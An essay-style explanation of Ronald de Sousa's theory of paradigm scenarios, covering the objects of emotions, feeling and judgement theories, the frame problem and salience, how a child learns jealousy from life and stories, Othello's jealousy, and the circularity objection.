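# Paradigm scenarios: how emotional patterns of attention are learned, and whether language models learn them from stories

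## Emotions, their objects and the problem of what to notice

A paradigm scenario is a typical situation, together with a set of normal responses to it, through which a person learns an emotion. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed the idea in 1979. In his view, an emotion such as fear or jealousy determines what a person notices. People learn these patterns of attention in early childhood, and stories and art later reinforce them. Because stories help shape these patterns, the theory also bears on language models, which learn by predicting text, much of it narrative. Whether they acquire the scenarios or only descriptions of them is an open question. The theory draws on older work in philosophy on two questions: what emotions are about, and how people manage to ignore most of what they could think about.

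### A dog on the path

A woman walking home finds a large dog standing across the path, barking and drooling, and she is afraid. The dog is de Sousa's example, from an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* that he wrote alone. It is useful because the question "what is her fear about?" has several correct answers.

The dog is what philosophers call the *target* of her fear, the particular thing or person an emotion is directed at. De Sousa's 1987 book, quoted in *Emotions, moods, and intentionality*, describes the target as "an actual particular to which that emotion relates." The dog's jaws and bark are the *focus*, the feature or features of the target on which the emotion fixes her attention. She may also be afraid that the dog will bite her. What follows the word "that" is the *propositional object*, a fact or state of affairs, real or imagined. In being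 afraid of the dog, she also treats it as dangerous. Danger is the *formal object* of fear, the property that the emotion ascribes to whatever it is about.

Emotions differ in which kinds of object they have. Love needs a target, but de Sousa is unconvinced by attempts to give it a propositional object, because there may be no sentence, however long, that captures what someone loves about Mary. Regret needs a propositional object, since to regret anything is to regret *that* something happened. Sadness does not need a target. Depression and elation sometimes have no particular object of any kind, and de Sousa prefers to class them as moods.

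The object of an emotion is easily confused with its cause. Suppose a drunk man takes offence at an innocent remark. The drink caused his annoyance, but he is annoyed at an insulting quality in the remark. Since he imagined that quality, it cannot have caused anything.

Imaginary objects also complicate the definition of a target as an "actual particular", which has to exist. The later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), which de Sousa wrote with the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, drops that condition and lists Homer Simpson among the possible targets of love. The looser definition suits a theory in which stories teach emotions, because a child's fear of the wolf in a fairy tale surely has a target.

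The formal object is the most important of the four. De Sousa took the notion from Anthony Kenny's *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), which had revived it from medieval philosophy. Kenny defined the formal object of a mental state as the characteristic a thing must have if the state is to relate to it at all. De Sousa thought this too strong. Read literally, it makes fear of a harmless dog impossible, when such fear is merely mistaken. In his weaker version, the frightened person ascribes danger to the dog and can be wrong. If the dog is a shih-tzu, her fear has a target, but the target isn't dangerous. When the target does have the ascribed property, the emotion is *fitting*, or correct about its object.

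This risks being circular. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the formal object of the woman's fear as "frightening", and "she is frightened because it is frightening" does not explain much. "Dangerous" is better, because a neighbour who feels no fear can find out whether the dog bites. For other emotions, the candidates come mostly from the psychologist Richard Lazarus: a slight for anger, a loss for sadness, and a failure to live up to one's ideal of oneself for shame. The 2018 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls assigning formal objects controversial, because it implies that each emotion conceptually involves ascribing one specific property.

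### Feelings and judgements

The simplest theory of emotions leaves out their objects and treats each emotion as a feeling. On this view, emotions differ in how they feel, as the taste of chocolate differs from a pain in the lower back. William James gave the theory its best-known form in 1884. He argued that when a person perceives danger, the perception causes changes in the body, and fear is the awareness of those changes. James concluded that we are "afraid because we tremble", not the other way around. Carl Lange published a similar view at about the same time, so psychologists speak of the James-Lange theory.

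If emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, different emotions need different bodily changes. The physiologist Walter Cannon argued in 1929 that the internal organs react in the same way in fear and in anger. Philosophers often cite an experiment by the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer (1962) in his support. They injected people with epinephrine, a stimulant, and put each of them in a room with an actor who behaved either angrily or with silly high spirits. The subjects' mood tended to follow the actor's, so the same drug accompanied anger in some people and euphoria in others. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the injection supplied the arousal and the experiment therefore doesn't show whether anger and euphoria that arise in the ordinary way have their own bodily signatures. According to the older encyclopedia entry, later research found distinct bodily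 profiles for a few emotions, but the 2018 entry describes the matter as unsettled.

De Sousa's case against feeling theories does not depend on how that dispute ends. His example is guilt, embarrassment and shame. A man might open a letter addressed to his sister and feel his face burn. If he is thinking of the wrong he has done her, the emotion is guilt. If he is thinking that the postman saw him do it, it is embarrassment, and if he is thinking about what sort of person opens other people's letters, it is shame. A good enough instrument might find some difference in the burning, but we tell the three cases apart by what the man takes his situation to be, that is, by their objects.

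Feeling theories also have trouble explaining how people can give reasons for their emotions. Someone who is angry can defend the anger by pointing to the other person's contemptuous tone, and a listener can accept or reject that defence. No one can defend the taste of chocolate in this way. If an emotion were only a sensation, it would make no sense to ask whether it was justified, yet people often ask this about each other's emotions.

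Judgement theories handle both difficulties well. They identify an emotion with a judgement about the world, an idea the Stoics held in antiquity and Robert Solomon revived in *The Passions* (1976). My anger at you is my judgement that you have wronged me. Judgements have objects and answer to reasons, and the theories can distinguish guilt from shame because they are different judgements. Solomon added that people choose their emotions and are responsible for them. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (2018), an interview with the philosopher Carolyn Price, de Sousa calls the two claims a provocation, "doubly outrageous" and apparently inconsistent.

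The standard counterexample to the view that emotions are judgements is fear of flying. A passenger may know that flying is the safest way to travel and still be afraid, so judging that she is in danger isn't necessary for her fear. Nor is a judgement sufficient for an emotion, since I can conclude that my butler is up to no good and feel nothing.

A defender of the judgement theory can reply, as de Sousa notes, that the example shows only that an emotion's content differs from a belief's. Fear of flying might still have its own content, such as "this is dangerous", which the passenger's belief does not cancel. The reply is fair, but it concedes a good deal, because a state that persists against what one believes resembles perception more than judgement. In an optical illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal after one has measured them and found them equal. De Sousa has pressed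 the comparison with perception for decades, though in the interview he calls it metaphorical and warns that analogies "don't really explain anything".

John Deigh raises a further objection, which matters more for a theory about childhood. If every emotion is an attitude to a proposition, then creatures without language, including animals and infants, have no emotions. In de Sousa's account, infants begin learning emotions before they can state any proposition. He therefore needs emotions to have objects, as judgement theories say, without being judgements.

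### The frame problem and salience

Even if the frightened passenger is not judging that the plane is unsafe, she is certainly attending to some things and not others. She hears each change in the pitch of the engines and watches the wing flex. The accident statistics don't hold her attention, though she could recite them. De Sousa built his theory on how emotion directs attention, which he thought important because of a puzzle about rational decision.

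The woman facing the dog could stand still, back away, walk past, shout, or climb the wall beside the path. A perfectly careful reasoner would work out the consequences of each option before choosing. If each action has, at a modest estimate, ten immediate consequences, each of those has ten of its own, and she follows the chain for six steps, then a single option has 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,110 consequences. At one per second, with no sleep, she needs almost thirteen days to check one option and about sixty-four days to check all five. Thinking faster helps only if the chain stays short. A machine that checked a million consequences a second would get through six steps for one option in about a second, but twelve steps would take it almost thirteen days.

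Nearly all of those consequences are irrelevant. If she climbs the wall, for example, she will get moss on her coat and arrive home at a slightly different time. She can't save time by skipping the irrelevant consequences, because she would have to examine each one to find out whether it is irrelevant, and examining them all takes thirteen days. This is the *frame problem*, the problem of ignoring what is irrelevant without first examining it. In artificial intelligence the name originally referred to a narrower technical problem, how to state in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. De Sousa uses it in the broad sense. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the number of possible goals, and the number of consequences of any one strategy, as infinite or virtually so, which means the count above is too low.

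People do not stand on paths for thirteen days, and the entry suggests that this "may well be due to our capacity for emotions". The link is *salience*, which is how strongly a feature, a question or an inference stands out among all those available. For the frightened woman, the dog's teeth, the distance to the gate and the question of whether the dog is on a chain are salient. The snail never occurs to her, so she does not have to consider and dismiss it. De Sousa proposes, as the philosopher Amélie Rorty does in outline, that an emotion is fundamentally a pattern of salience that covers what a person attends to, what she asks and which conclusions she is ready to draw. In the interview with Price he says, without the "may", that emotions solve the frame problem by controlling salience.

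The proposal explains the cases that were difficult for the other theories. The passenger stays afraid despite her belief about accident rates because that belief does not by itself change what stands out to her. Guilt and shame differ because the man with his sister's letter dwells on her when he feels guilty and on himself when he feels ashamed. The proposal also distinguishes emotions that have the same target. A woman in love thinks only of her beloved and notices none of his faults. When her love turns to anger, she still thinks only of him but notices quite different things about him.

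An emotion may be more than a pattern of salience. A detective can find a muddy footprint highly salient without feeling any real emotion, and a defender of James will say that the detective lacks the bodily response, such as trembling. De Sousa's stronger claim is about what emotions contribute to thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits him and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, working independently, with persuading the field that emotions matter to decision-making.

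### From the 1979 article to the 1990 paper

When de Sousa began, most philosophers saw the relation between emotion and reason differently. His article *The rationality of emotions* (1979), in the Canadian journal *Dialogue*, opens with the Latin saying that anger is a brief madness, then complains about both the enemies and the friends of emotion. The enemies think passion blinds us, while the friends, from Hume onward, mostly agree that reason only calculates means, and so leave emotions outside its reach. Decision theory had ways of assessing desires and actions but treated emotions only as disturbances. The article already had the central idea, that emotions have the shape of a story and tend to rehearse scenarios from early life, but not the taxonomy of objects. In a note, de Sousa declines to give one and says he speaks of "evoking situations" to stay vague on the point. In another,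 he asks how far literature can invent scenarios that produce authentic emotions when a reader applies them to her own life, a question that has become more important since.

The book, *The Rationality of Emotion*, followed in 1987. De Sousa had written much of it during a sabbatical in Vancouver in 1984. It distinguished targets from propositional objects and made the frame problem central. "Emotions, Education, and Time" appeared in *Metaphilosophy* in 1990 (de Sousa, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2024). It discusses difficulties that paradigm scenarios raise for education, above all how anyone matures emotionally if the early patterns are so hard to change. De Sousa told Price in 2018 that he had never seen a discussion of the paper. He thought other writers had picked up the idea of paradigm scenarios because it was not very original, going back to Freud "if not to Aristotle", and he said that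 it remained underdeveloped.

Saying that fear makes teeth salient does not explain why fear draws attention to teeth in particular, or why jealousy draws it to a glance or an unexplained absence. De Sousa says in the interview that we have "learned" what is likely to be relevant, both through evolution and within a single life. Evolution may account for the teeth, but it is much less likely to account for the significance of an opened letter, since letters are recent and the rules about opening them vary. For emotions like jealousy, the pattern of attention has to come largely from a person's own history. De Sousa proposes that it comes from paradigm scenarios, each of which includes a typical situation and the normal responses to it.

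## What a paradigm scenario contains and how it gives an emotion its object

De Sousa defines a paradigm scenario in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he summarises his 1987 book. A scenario consists of "a situation type providing the characteristic objects of the specific emotion-type" and a set of characteristic or "normal" responses to that situation.

The situation type for jealousy is roughly one in which a person relies on another's affection and a third person seems to be getting it. This situation gives jealousy all the kinds of object that the woman's fear of the dog had. The target is usually the rival. The focus might be a glance, or a hand left too long on a shoulder. The propositional object might be that the loved person laughs more at the rival's jokes. The formal object is harder to put into words, but de Sousa conveys it well enough in the 2003 version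 of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where, citing the philosopher Gabriele Taylor, he has a jealous person complain of someone's "poaching on my emotional property."

The responses can be of many kinds. In the 2018 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, de Sousa and Scarantino break a hiker's fear of a grizzly bear down into a faster heartbeat, raised eyelids, an urge to flee and a narrowing of attention. A jealous person watches, asks where the other has been, clings, and picks quarrels about something else. De Sousa thinks that "a complex and controversial mix of biological and cultural factors" settles what is normal, and by "normal" he does not mean good. A toddler cries without being taught to when someone takes her place on a lap, but an officer of the 1820s needed many lessons before he responded to an insult by thinking of a duel with pistols. In a note to *The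 rationality of emotions* (1979), de Sousa left it to sociobiology to find out how many familiar scenarios go back to genetically programmed dispositions.

De Sousa's definition includes both the situation and the response, whereas psychologists have tended to define emotions by one or the other. Richard Lazarus thought that a person's appraisal of the situation completely determines which emotion the person has, while Nico Frijda distinguished emotions by what they make a person ready to do. Either part alone can leave the emotion unclear. A woman who loses her job to a colleague may be sad, angry or jealous about the same event, and her response helps distinguish these. We also need to know the situation to tell whether a child with her hands over her face is ashamed or playing hide-and-seek.

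### A child and a new baby

According to de Sousa, we learn paradigm scenarios in a fixed order. The first come from daily life in early childhood. Stories, art and the surrounding culture then reinforce them, and later literature and other arts supplement and refine them.

Nora is two and a half when her parents bring home a baby, Tom. On the first evening, while her mother feeds him in the armchair, Nora pulls at her mother's sleeve, tries to climb onto her lap, and finally pinches Tom's foot. Nobody taught her to do this, and she doesn't know the word "jealous".

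Her father picks her up and says, "You're jealous of Tom, aren't you?" He has given Nora a word and linked what she did to one situation, the baby on the lap, although she was also tired, the room was dark, and supper was late. If he had said "You're tired", he would have linked the pinch to her tiredness instead. A grandmother who said "What a wicked thing to do to your brother" would have begun teaching her guilt, with the pinch as part of the situation instead of part of the response. The same thirty seconds can therefore go into three different scenarios, depending on what the adult says.

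Adults also teach without naming anything. *Czy emocje mogą być racjonalne?* (2016), a study of de Sousa's theory written in Polish by the philosopher Andrzej Dąbrowski, describes small children imitating their parents' reactions and watching how their mother and father treat each other. Children also learn from siblings and other children. Nora may notice that her father goes quiet when a neighbour makes her mother laugh. When her friend Leo chooses to sit with someone else at nursery, she tries going quiet. The situation is like the one in the armchair, but she has changed her response to fit how people behave at home.

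Later she also learns from stories. At six she hears about Joseph, whose father loves him more than his other sons and gives him a splendid coat. The brothers sell him to slave traders and bring the coat home soaked in goat's blood. She recognises the situation from her own life, because the coat is a visible sign of favour, as the lap was. The story adds things she has not lived through, namely the consequences of acting on the feeling without restraint and the father's grief.

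At nineteen Nora reads Proust. Swann stands at night below a lighted window, certain that Odette is inside with another man, and feels something close to pleasure at the thought of learning the truth. He knocks and finds he has the wrong house. Nora had not known that jealousy could be a kind of desire for information, or that it could be ridiculous. This is what de Sousa means by refinement. Her scenario for jealousy now has a new focus (whatever one doesn't know about the other person's evening) and a new response. In the 2003 entry, he says that two cases a neurologist would count as the same emotion might have little in common when examined as closely as Proust examines them.

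In this ordering a story never has to start from nothing. Joseph's brothers make sense to Nora because of the armchair.

The first stage leaves it unclear whether Nora was jealous before her father spoke. She may have been, in which case he taught her only what to call it. Or she may have been in a state of undirected distress, which became jealousy as the adults around her classified it. De Sousa's remarks support both readings. He describes scenarios as establishing an "emotional repertoire", which suggests that people acquire the emotions themselves. But he also told Price that some of the emotions researchers call basic probably have close analogues in animals without language, which have nobody to name emotions for them. A middle position seems the most defensible. Nora already had some feeling about her mother and the baby, and the teaching separated it from tiredness and temper and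 made it available on other occasions, such as with Leo at the nursery. How well experiments on children support this view is a separate question.

### How the scenario fixes the formal object

According to Dąbrowski, de Sousa holds that paradigm scenarios set the basic meaning of each emotion, and that people learn formal objects through them. On this view, emotions have a *semantics*, which means that, like words, they have meanings and can apply correctly or incorrectly. Someone who calls a harmless mushroom "poisonous" is wrong, whereas an itch has no semantics because there is nothing for it to be wrong about.

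Dąbrowski applies the claim to fear. People meet particular things, such as snakes, wolves and bears, which have ordinary properties like sharp teeth, claws, strength and a tendency to attack. In those encounters, the properties turn out to be dangerous. Danger is a different kind of property, since nothing can be dangerous without some other feature that makes it so. The learner meets danger only through the animals, in scenes where the normal response is to freeze or run. The formal object of fear is what those scenes have in common.

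The same steps apply to Nora. Her mother's bent head, the blanket and the occupied lap are ordinary features of the room. They matter because somebody else is getting affection she counted on. She couldn't state this at two and a half, but she doesn't need to, because her grasp of the formal object consists in being able to respond to scenes of that type, including new ones. This also answers Deigh's worry about creatures without language, since a scene can direct her emotion at something before she can put any proposition into words.

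Appealing to paradigm scenarios also helps with the threatened circularity. "Fear is of whatever is relevantly like *these* scenes" at least refers to something outside the emotion, though the definition now depends heavily on what "relevantly like" means.

An emotion's formal object determines both which emotion a person has and what would make that emotion correct. De Sousa explained to Price that he got this idea from a distinction between the *satisfaction* and the *success* of beliefs and desires. A belief or desire is satisfied when the world is as it represents it, and successful when it achieves the point of having that kind of state. For belief, these coincide. If someone believes the train leaves at nine and it does, the belief is satisfied and has also done what beliefs are for. But a desire can be satisfied without being successful, because desire aims at what is good. If a man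 wants another drink and gets it, his desire is satisfied, but if the drink was bad for him, the desire did not succeed. An emotion's formal object gives its condition of success, so a fitting emotion is a successful one.

An emotion's meaning and its correctness are separate, as they are with words. De Sousa's example in the 2003 entry is racist disgust. We can understand the racist's reaction as disgust because of its link to the standard cases, presumably things like rotten meat, but that link doesn't make the target of the reaction disgusting.

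Unlike a word, an emotion can also be correct to a degree. In *Emotional Truth*, a symposium by de Sousa and Morton, de Sousa treats emotions as analogue representations, like a dial, and beliefs as digital ones, like a switch. We would expect this if emotions get their meaning from scenarios, because a new situation can resemble an old scene more or less closely. But the emotion fits the original scene at the armchair by definition, because that scene sets the standard. De Sousa recognises this as a problem.

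### Learning by example

Parents teach nouns in a similar way. A father points at a dog and says "dog", and after a few repetitions the child applies the word to dogs she has never seen. He gives no definition, and probably couldn't. De Sousa writes that the paradigm scenario "calibrates" the emotional repertoire, as one might set a scale with a standard weight. The dog the father points at likewise serves as a standard for using the word.

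One could instead learn each emotion from a definition. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka (1992), in *Defining emotion concepts*, argued that emotions can be defined using a small set of notions that she takes to exist in every language, among them GOOD, BAD, WANT, KNOW and HAPPEN. A definition of jealousy in her style might be: "I want this person to feel something good towards me; now I know this person feels it towards someone else; I don't want this; I feel something bad." She also calls these formulas scripts or scenarios, but she means them as necessary and sufficient conditions for the concept. A reader who understood the simple words could in principle learn the concept of jealousy from the definition. De Sousa's scenario, by contrast, is an example. According to Dąbrowski, de Sousa admits in the 1987 book that he cannot define emotion in general either.

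Some evidence suggests that people learn what counts as an emotion from examples. The 2018 encyclopedia entry reports work by Beverley Fehr and James Russell, who found that people consider some emotions better examples of the category than others. Fear is a better example than awe, and people disagree about whether boredom belongs at all. One would expect such gradations and disagreements if people learned the category from examples. The finding is suggestive at best, because it concerns the general word "emotion" and not jealousy or fear. People also rank examples of strictly defined categories, rating 3 a better example of an odd number than 447.

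Pointing leaves open what is being pointed at. Wittgenstein observed that someone who points to two nuts and says "This is called 'two'" may leave his listener thinking that "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's history, and further pointing won't settle it. De Sousa knew the problem well, having written his doctoral thesis on the philosophy of language at a time when, he told Price, people were discussing Quine's doctrine about translation.

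Nora's case is at least as open to interpretation. When her father says "jealous", the room contains a baby, a blanket, milk, a full armchair, and a small girl who has just pinched someone. The word could mean how one feels when there is nowhere to sit, or when somebody else has the milk. What determines that jealousy is about the mother's affection?

Nora's own behavior is part of the answer. She pulled at her mother's sleeve, not the blanket. If her father offers her another chair or a cup of milk, she goes on crying, but if her mother puts the baby down and holds her, she stops. What ends the response is good evidence of what it was about. A child learning the word "dog" brings no such response to the lesson. Later occasions narrow the object further. For example, Nora doesn't care when her mother holds a bag of shopping on her lap, but she does when her mother holds a visiting cousin.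 Adults also correct her: "You're not jealous, you're hungry."

So scenarios are better off than nouns in this respect, but the advantage creates a problem. If Nora's response had already singled out her mother's affection, her emotion had its object before anyone taught her anything, and the scenario seems to have named the object rather than supplied it. If her response hadn't singled anything out, her father's remark was hopelessly ambiguous. The frame problem also returns in a smaller form, because scenarios were supposed to explain how people come to notice the right things, but a child apparently has to notice the right things to learn a scenario.

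The solution has to involve biology. Infants must be born with some rough patterns of salience, such as an interest in faces and in where a carer's attention is going, which scenarios then sharpen and extend. De Sousa seems to accept this, since he told Price that evolved biases make some things easier for us to learn than others. Scenarios therefore probably contribute less to the object of sibling jealousy than de Sousa's definition suggests, but they contribute a good deal more to the object of the embarrassment felt by a man caught with his sister's letter.

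De Sousa doesn't claim to have explained what makes a new situation similar enough to an old one. He said in 2018 that much remained to be done to understand how the brain registers similarity among situations, and this was one of his reasons for calling the whole idea underdeveloped.

### Roles and a plot

The noun comparison also leaves out the fact that "jealousy", unlike "dog", applies to an arrangement of people and what happens among them, not to a thing. According to a catalogue summary of de Sousa's 1987 book, learning emotions from paradigm scenarios gives them "an essentially dramatic structure".

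A drama of jealousy has three roles: someone who relies on another person's affection, that other person, and a rival. Envy has only two, a person and somebody who has what she wants. Different people can fill these roles, so the armchair scene can matter thirty years later. When Nora's husband bends over his phone, smiling, to answer a colleague, he takes her mother's role and the colleague takes Tom's.

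A drama also has a plot, or order of events. Nora is secure, a rival arrives, her mother's attention goes elsewhere, Nora tries to get it back, and she succeeds or fails. If her mother had instead held Tom all afternoon, then put him down and turned to Nora, the people and the lap would be the same, but Nora would feel relief or triumph.

De Sousa supports the point about time with the philosopher Richard Wollheim's observation that it makes no sense to suppose someone was intensely jealous, or in a consuming rage, for only a fraction of a second. De Sousa explains this by saying that each episode of emotion plays out a story, and stories take time. The observation is good, but it doesn't by itself show that emotions have plots, because things without a story, such as soup cooling, also take time. Nor does it hold for every emotion, since fear of an object that suddenly looms up can be over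 almost at once. The change of order in Nora's afternoon is better evidence for a plot than the length of her jealousy, and the case for a plot is stronger for jealousy and grief than for fright.

In the encyclopedia entry, de Sousa credits Amélie Rorty with the idea of narrative structure. In "Explaining Emotions" (1978), she asks why an emotion sometimes persists after the belief that seemed to justify it has gone, and looks for the answer in the events of a particular person's life that formed their habits of attention. In later work, she argues that we can identify an attitude like love only through the history of the two people involved. Peter Goldie, in *The Emotions* (2000), starts from a life as someone might tell it. He argues that an emotion consists of thoughts, feelings, bodily changes and actions spread over weeks or years, which belong together because they form part of one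 intelligible narrative.

The three philosophers put the story in different places. For de Sousa, it belongs to the type of emotion, so anyone who has learned jealousy has learned roughly the same plot. His approach explains why a stranger can recognise what is happening to Nora. Rorty's explains why a bent head in particular upsets her so much. Goldie's explains why her silence on Monday and her search through her husband's messages on Thursday are parts of a single jealousy.

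De Sousa probably needs some of what Rorty offers. Dąbrowski reports de Sousa's view that typically human emotions have targets that nothing can replace. A field mouse fears anything that looks like a fox, whether or not it is one. But Nora wanted her own mother, and an equally affectionate aunt with an empty lap would not have satisfied her. Anyone who fits a role in a scenario can fill it, so the scenario alone can't explain why only her mother would do, but Nora's history with her can.

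### Freud, Aristotle and *li*

De Sousa named Freud, along with Aristotle, as a source of the idea of paradigm scenarios. In what Freud called transference, a patient comes to respond to her analyst as she once responded to someone in her childhood. A note in the 1979 article distinguishes two ways an analyst can use scenarios. He can fit the patient into a known plot, such as an oedipal one, and draw the textbook conclusions. Or he can let himself feel an emotion that seems to spring from a certain scenario, and let it guide what he infers. De Sousa thought that every good analyst aims at the second, although it is risky for an analyst whose own analysis was unsuccessful.

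De Sousa takes from Aristotle the idea that virtue is a matter of acquired habits. He understands these habits as emotional dispositions that "concentrate our attention on only certain aspects of any given situation" and bring only certain responses to mind. These two effects nearly match the two parts of the definition of a paradigm scenario. Aristotle, however, wanted children to learn the "right emotion to the right degree at the right time", a phrase de Sousa quotes in *Moral Emotions*. A paradigm scenario contains only the *normal* response, and the responses a child learns as normal at home can be cruel or stupid.

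De Sousa also told Price that one of his students, later a professor at the City University of New York, had argued in a course essay that emotional education through paradigm scenarios was essentially equivalent to the Confucian concept of *li*. *Li* covers ritual and propriety, from funerals to the way a son greets his father. De Sousa added that he had always found Confucianism oppressive because of its emphasis on hierarchy and authority.

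The comparison with *li* has some merit. In the *Analects*, a disciple, Zai Wo, suggests that one year of mourning for a parent would be enough, instead of the customary three. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing brocade after one year. Zai Wo says he would, and Confucius tells him to go ahead. Once Zai Wo has left, Confucius complains that he lacks feeling, and points out that a child spends three years in its parents' arms. Here too, the culture attaches a set of responses to a type of situation, and expects a person who has learned them properly to feel the grief as well as perform it. But adults can study, discuss and, like Zai Wo, dispute the conduct that *li* prescribes, whereas Nora, at two and a half, could not dispute her father's account of what she was feeling.

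## How a scenario directs attention once a situation evokes it

By her thirties, Nora has a stock of scenarios and mostly uses them in situations new to her. One evening her husband comes home two hours late, puts his phone face down on the table and says work was fine. On the surface, this doesn't resemble the armchair. But in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, de Sousa writes that people interpret new situations through their scenarios. When a scenario "suggests itself as an interpretation", he says, it rearranges what a person is disposed to perceive, think and infer.

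The evening resembles the old scene because attention that Nora relies on is going elsewhere. She sees it as the same type of situation, with her husband in her mother's place and somebody unknown in Tom's. Her attention then shifts. She notices the phone, remembers that he has mentioned a colleague called Anna twice this week, and wonders who else was at the office at eight. The word "fine" now strikes her as evasive, though he says it most evenings. Finally, she responds as her father did, by going quiet.

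Nora didn't choose this interpretation. If she had remembered that her mother-in-law was waiting for scan results, the same phone and the same "fine" would have looked like worry, and she would have asked about the scan. People can sometimes switch interpretations deliberately, which de Sousa calls "re-gestalting". In *Are Our Emotions True Cognitions?* (2015), he told Dąbrowski about flight attendants who learned in training to see drunk and angry passengers as babies having a tantrum. An attendant who sees a tantrum rather than an insult looks for what is upsetting the passenger instead of looking for someone to blame.

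### Othello before and after

De Sousa's example is Shakespeare's Othello, a general who comes to believe, falsely, that his wife Desdemona is sleeping with Cassio, his former lieutenant. His ensign Iago convinces him in one long scene, and for much of it Iago makes no accusation. When Cassio leaves Desdemona as Othello approaches, Iago mutters that he doesn't like it, but when Othello asks what he said, Iago answers "Nothing". He asks whether Cassio knew of Othello's love during the courtship. Othello says that he did, and that he often carried messages between the couple. Iago says "Indeed?" and won't explain why. He advises Othello to watch his wife with Cassio.

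In de Sousa's summary, Iago directs Othello's attention, suggests questions for him to ask, and hints that there are inferences to draw without drawing them himself. Othello could dispute an accusation, but he is less likely to dispute a conclusion that he seems to have reached on his own. Most of what he comes to treat as evidence is also something he has known or could have found out all along:

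| What Othello has to go on | Before he is jealous | Once he is jealous |
|---|---|---|
| Desdemona deceived her father in order to marry him. | Her father warns that she may deceive her husband too. Othello stakes his life on her faith. | Iago reminds him of the same deception, and Othello agrees that it happened and broods on it. |
| She talks freely, enjoys company, and sings and dances well. | He counts these things among her virtues. | He notices that her palm is moist and takes it as a sign that she is too free. |
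| She wants Cassio to have his post back. | He asks only that it wait, then gives in because he can refuse her nothing. | He hears her pleas as pleas for a lover. |
| Her attendant, Emilia, is often with her. | He has nothing to ask Emilia. | He asks whether the two ever whispered or sent her away. She says never, and he discounts her answer. |

De Sousa says that once Othello is jealous, he finds inferences compelling that he would not even have thought of before, though the evidence is the same. De Sousa compares the influence of emotion to that of a committee chair, who influences the answers by choosing the questions and can leave the rest to the facts.

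Othello does have some new evidence, because Iago appears to suspect Desdemona. Othello trusts Iago, and it is reasonable to give a trusted friend's suspicion some weight. That may explain why his doubts begin, but it doesn't explain his treatment of Emilia. Her answers are the best evidence he has about what happens when he is away, and he sets them aside because they don't fit his suspicion.

The handkerchief fits de Sousa's account less neatly than he suggests. In that account, Othello's attention turns to it, and to Desdemona's friendship with Cassio, before he says farewell to his "tranquil mind". In the play, the farewell comes first. Othello then demands proof, and Iago falsely claims to have seen Cassio wipe his beard with the handkerchief, which gives Othello new evidence. Still, Othello was beside Desdemona when she dropped the handkerchief, and he had brushed it aside himself.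 When he later asks her for it, he says that losing it would be as ruinous as giving it away, so even the innocent explanation would count against her.

Othello's change of mind also changes the role he gives Cassio. While he sees Cassio as the friend who helped him court Desdemona, Cassio's ease with her seems normal. Once he sees Cassio as a rival, that ease looks suspicious, and so does Cassio's help with the courtship. Othello demands proof, spies on Cassio and kills Desdemona, then calls himself an honourable murderer. Part of this response comes from his culture's idea of how a wronged husband behaves. The play illustrates what an emotion does to attention, but Shakespeare does not tell us how Othello learned jealousy.

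### How this might solve the frame problem

Othello's narrowed attention ruins him, but de Sousa thinks people could not decide anything without this kind of narrowing. Raamy Majeed's *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* quotes the central claim from de Sousa's 1987 book, that an emotion limits the information a creature takes into account, the inferences it draws "from a potential infinity", and the options among which it chooses.

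Majeed gives three reasons why reasoning alone could not do this. Checking every piece of knowledge for relevance would take too much effort. Even someone who could manage it would not finish before a mugger attacked. If the possible inferences are infinite, she could never check them all, however fast she reasoned.

The woman facing the dog had five options, with about 5.6 million consequences over six steps. Suppose fear leaves her with two options, standing still and backing away, and brings to mind only three consequences of each, then three further consequences of each of those. She then has 2 × (3 + 9) = 24 consequences to think about. The rest don't come to mind, so she never has to reject them. Fear also gives her the aim of not being bitten, which she uses to judge the 24 consequences.

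In *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, Seager describes a man to whom the relevant fact did not stand out. M. cleaned the tanks of petrol lorries. He began filling one with water, a standard way of forcing out flammable vapour, and came back an hour later to check the level. It was too dark to see, so he lit a cigarette lighter. M. presumably knew about the vapour from his job and could easily have inferred that a flame might cause an explosion, but this apparently did not come to mind while he was wondering about the water level.

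On de Sousa's theory, a lively fear of petrol fumes would have stopped M. without his having to reason about it. But a strict habit of leaving his lighter in the changing room would also have saved him, even if he felt no fear. *Humans' Emotional Capacity as a Solution to the Frame Problem* (Sabramiz, 2026) similarly argues that anyone who says unconscious emotions filter out irrelevant information has to explain why unconscious inferences and rules of thumb couldn't do the same. The frame problem is therefore a stronger reason to think that people need some filter than to think that the filter is always emotional.

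### The circularity objection

An emotion is supposed to pick out the features of a situation that matter, but the situation has to evoke the emotion first. This is hardly a puzzle when a barking dog causes fear, but it is when a slight causes anger. Suppose that at the end of a meeting a manager thanks everybody by name except Priya, and she is angry. To be angry about this, she has to take it as a slight. To do that, she must already have picked out the missing name, the work she did and the fact that the manager knew about it, from among the temperature, the seating order, the broken projector and countless other things the manager didn't say.

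Sabramiz presents the objection as a reversal of de Sousa's explanation, in which emotion determines what is salient. If a person has to make the relevant discriminations before the emotion can guide her, what is salient determines which emotion she feels. The Othello example seems to favour the critics, since Iago first changes what stands out to Othello, and the jealousy follows.

Seager finds the same circularity in an earlier proposal from artificial intelligence. In the 1970s, researchers such as Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky gave programs knowledge in packages called scripts and frames, so that a program dealing with a restaurant could use facts about menus and waiters. Seager objects that anyone who sorts knowledge into such packages must already be able to tell what is relevant to what. He thinks well of de Sousa's proposal and does not apply the objection to it, but a paradigm scenario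 is also a package, and something has to select the right one.

In a 2016 paper that Sabramiz summarises, Madeleine Ransom distinguishes filtering information within a known context from identifying the context. She accepts that emotions, along with habits, skills and cues in the surroundings, may help with the filtering, but she doubts that emotions explain how people identify the context. Although anger can guide what Priya dwells on once she sees the meeting as a slight, her difficulty is in identifying the context.

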